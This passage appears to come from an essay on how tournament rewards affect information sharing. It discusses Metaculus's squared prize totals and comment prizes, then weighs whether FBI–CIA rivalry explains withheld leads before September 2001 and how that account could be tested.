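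Squaring the totals makes leaders lose more money for each point they give away. A forecaster with 200 points earns four times as much as one with 100, and loses about twice as much per point. Metaculus considered dividing prizes in proportion to the totals, but found that this spread the money too thinly and wanted to reward top forecasters more. Squaring should encourage effort and discourage sharing, as a larger prize spread does.

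Metaculus also hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions so that people can't just copy it. This protects forecasters who do their own research, but it delays what others can learn from them.

Other changes reward sharing directly. Metaculus now awards yearly medals for comments, and the Metaculus Cup sets aside part of its $5,000 in prizes for the ten best comments. Forecasters will post useful evidence if they expect the comment prize to be worth more than the points they give away by sharing it. The deadline may weaken this incentive, because comments qualify until the tournament ends and a forecaster could wait until rivals have little time left to use the evidence. The judges could prevent this by giving more credit to early comments.

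### The FBI and CIA before September 2001

Berg and colleagues describe the evidence that tournament rewards discourage information sharing as "surprisingly scant". They introduce their experiment with the failure to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001, which some people explain as the result of a tournament between the FBI and CIA. On this account, the agencies had leads that might have prevented the attacks if they had shared them, but each kept its leads to itself because it believed that only the agency that stopped a threat would be rewarded. Concern about information sharing helped to justify the creation of the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, which brought 22 agencies together, and an intelligence reform law in 2004.

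The database game cannot confirm this interpretation, because the game does not show whether the officials who held the leads saw themselves as contestants.

The silence could have had causes other than rivalry. The law or secrecy rules may have stopped officials from passing on a lead. Officials may not have realised that the other agency lacked it, like members of a group with a hidden profile, or nobody may have asked. Changing how agencies are rewarded would help if the problem was rivalry, but it would not remove a legal barrier, and analysts still would not know which facts another agency was missing.

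To test the rivalry account, researchers would need records of who held each lead and when, and whether they knew the other agency could use it. They would also need to know what officials expected to gain from their agency getting the credit. If rivalry was the cause, officials under the same legal restrictions should have withheld more when the other agency could have taken the credit than when it could not. They should also have kept passing on routine information while holding back their most valuable leads.

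The records would have to include leads that came to nothing and plots that the agencies stopped. If researchers looked only at missed warnings, they would find withholding in nearly every case but could not tell whether it was more common there than elsewhere. Comparing the years before and after the reorganisation would not answer the question either, because the government changed the agencies' structure, legal duties and funding at about the same time.
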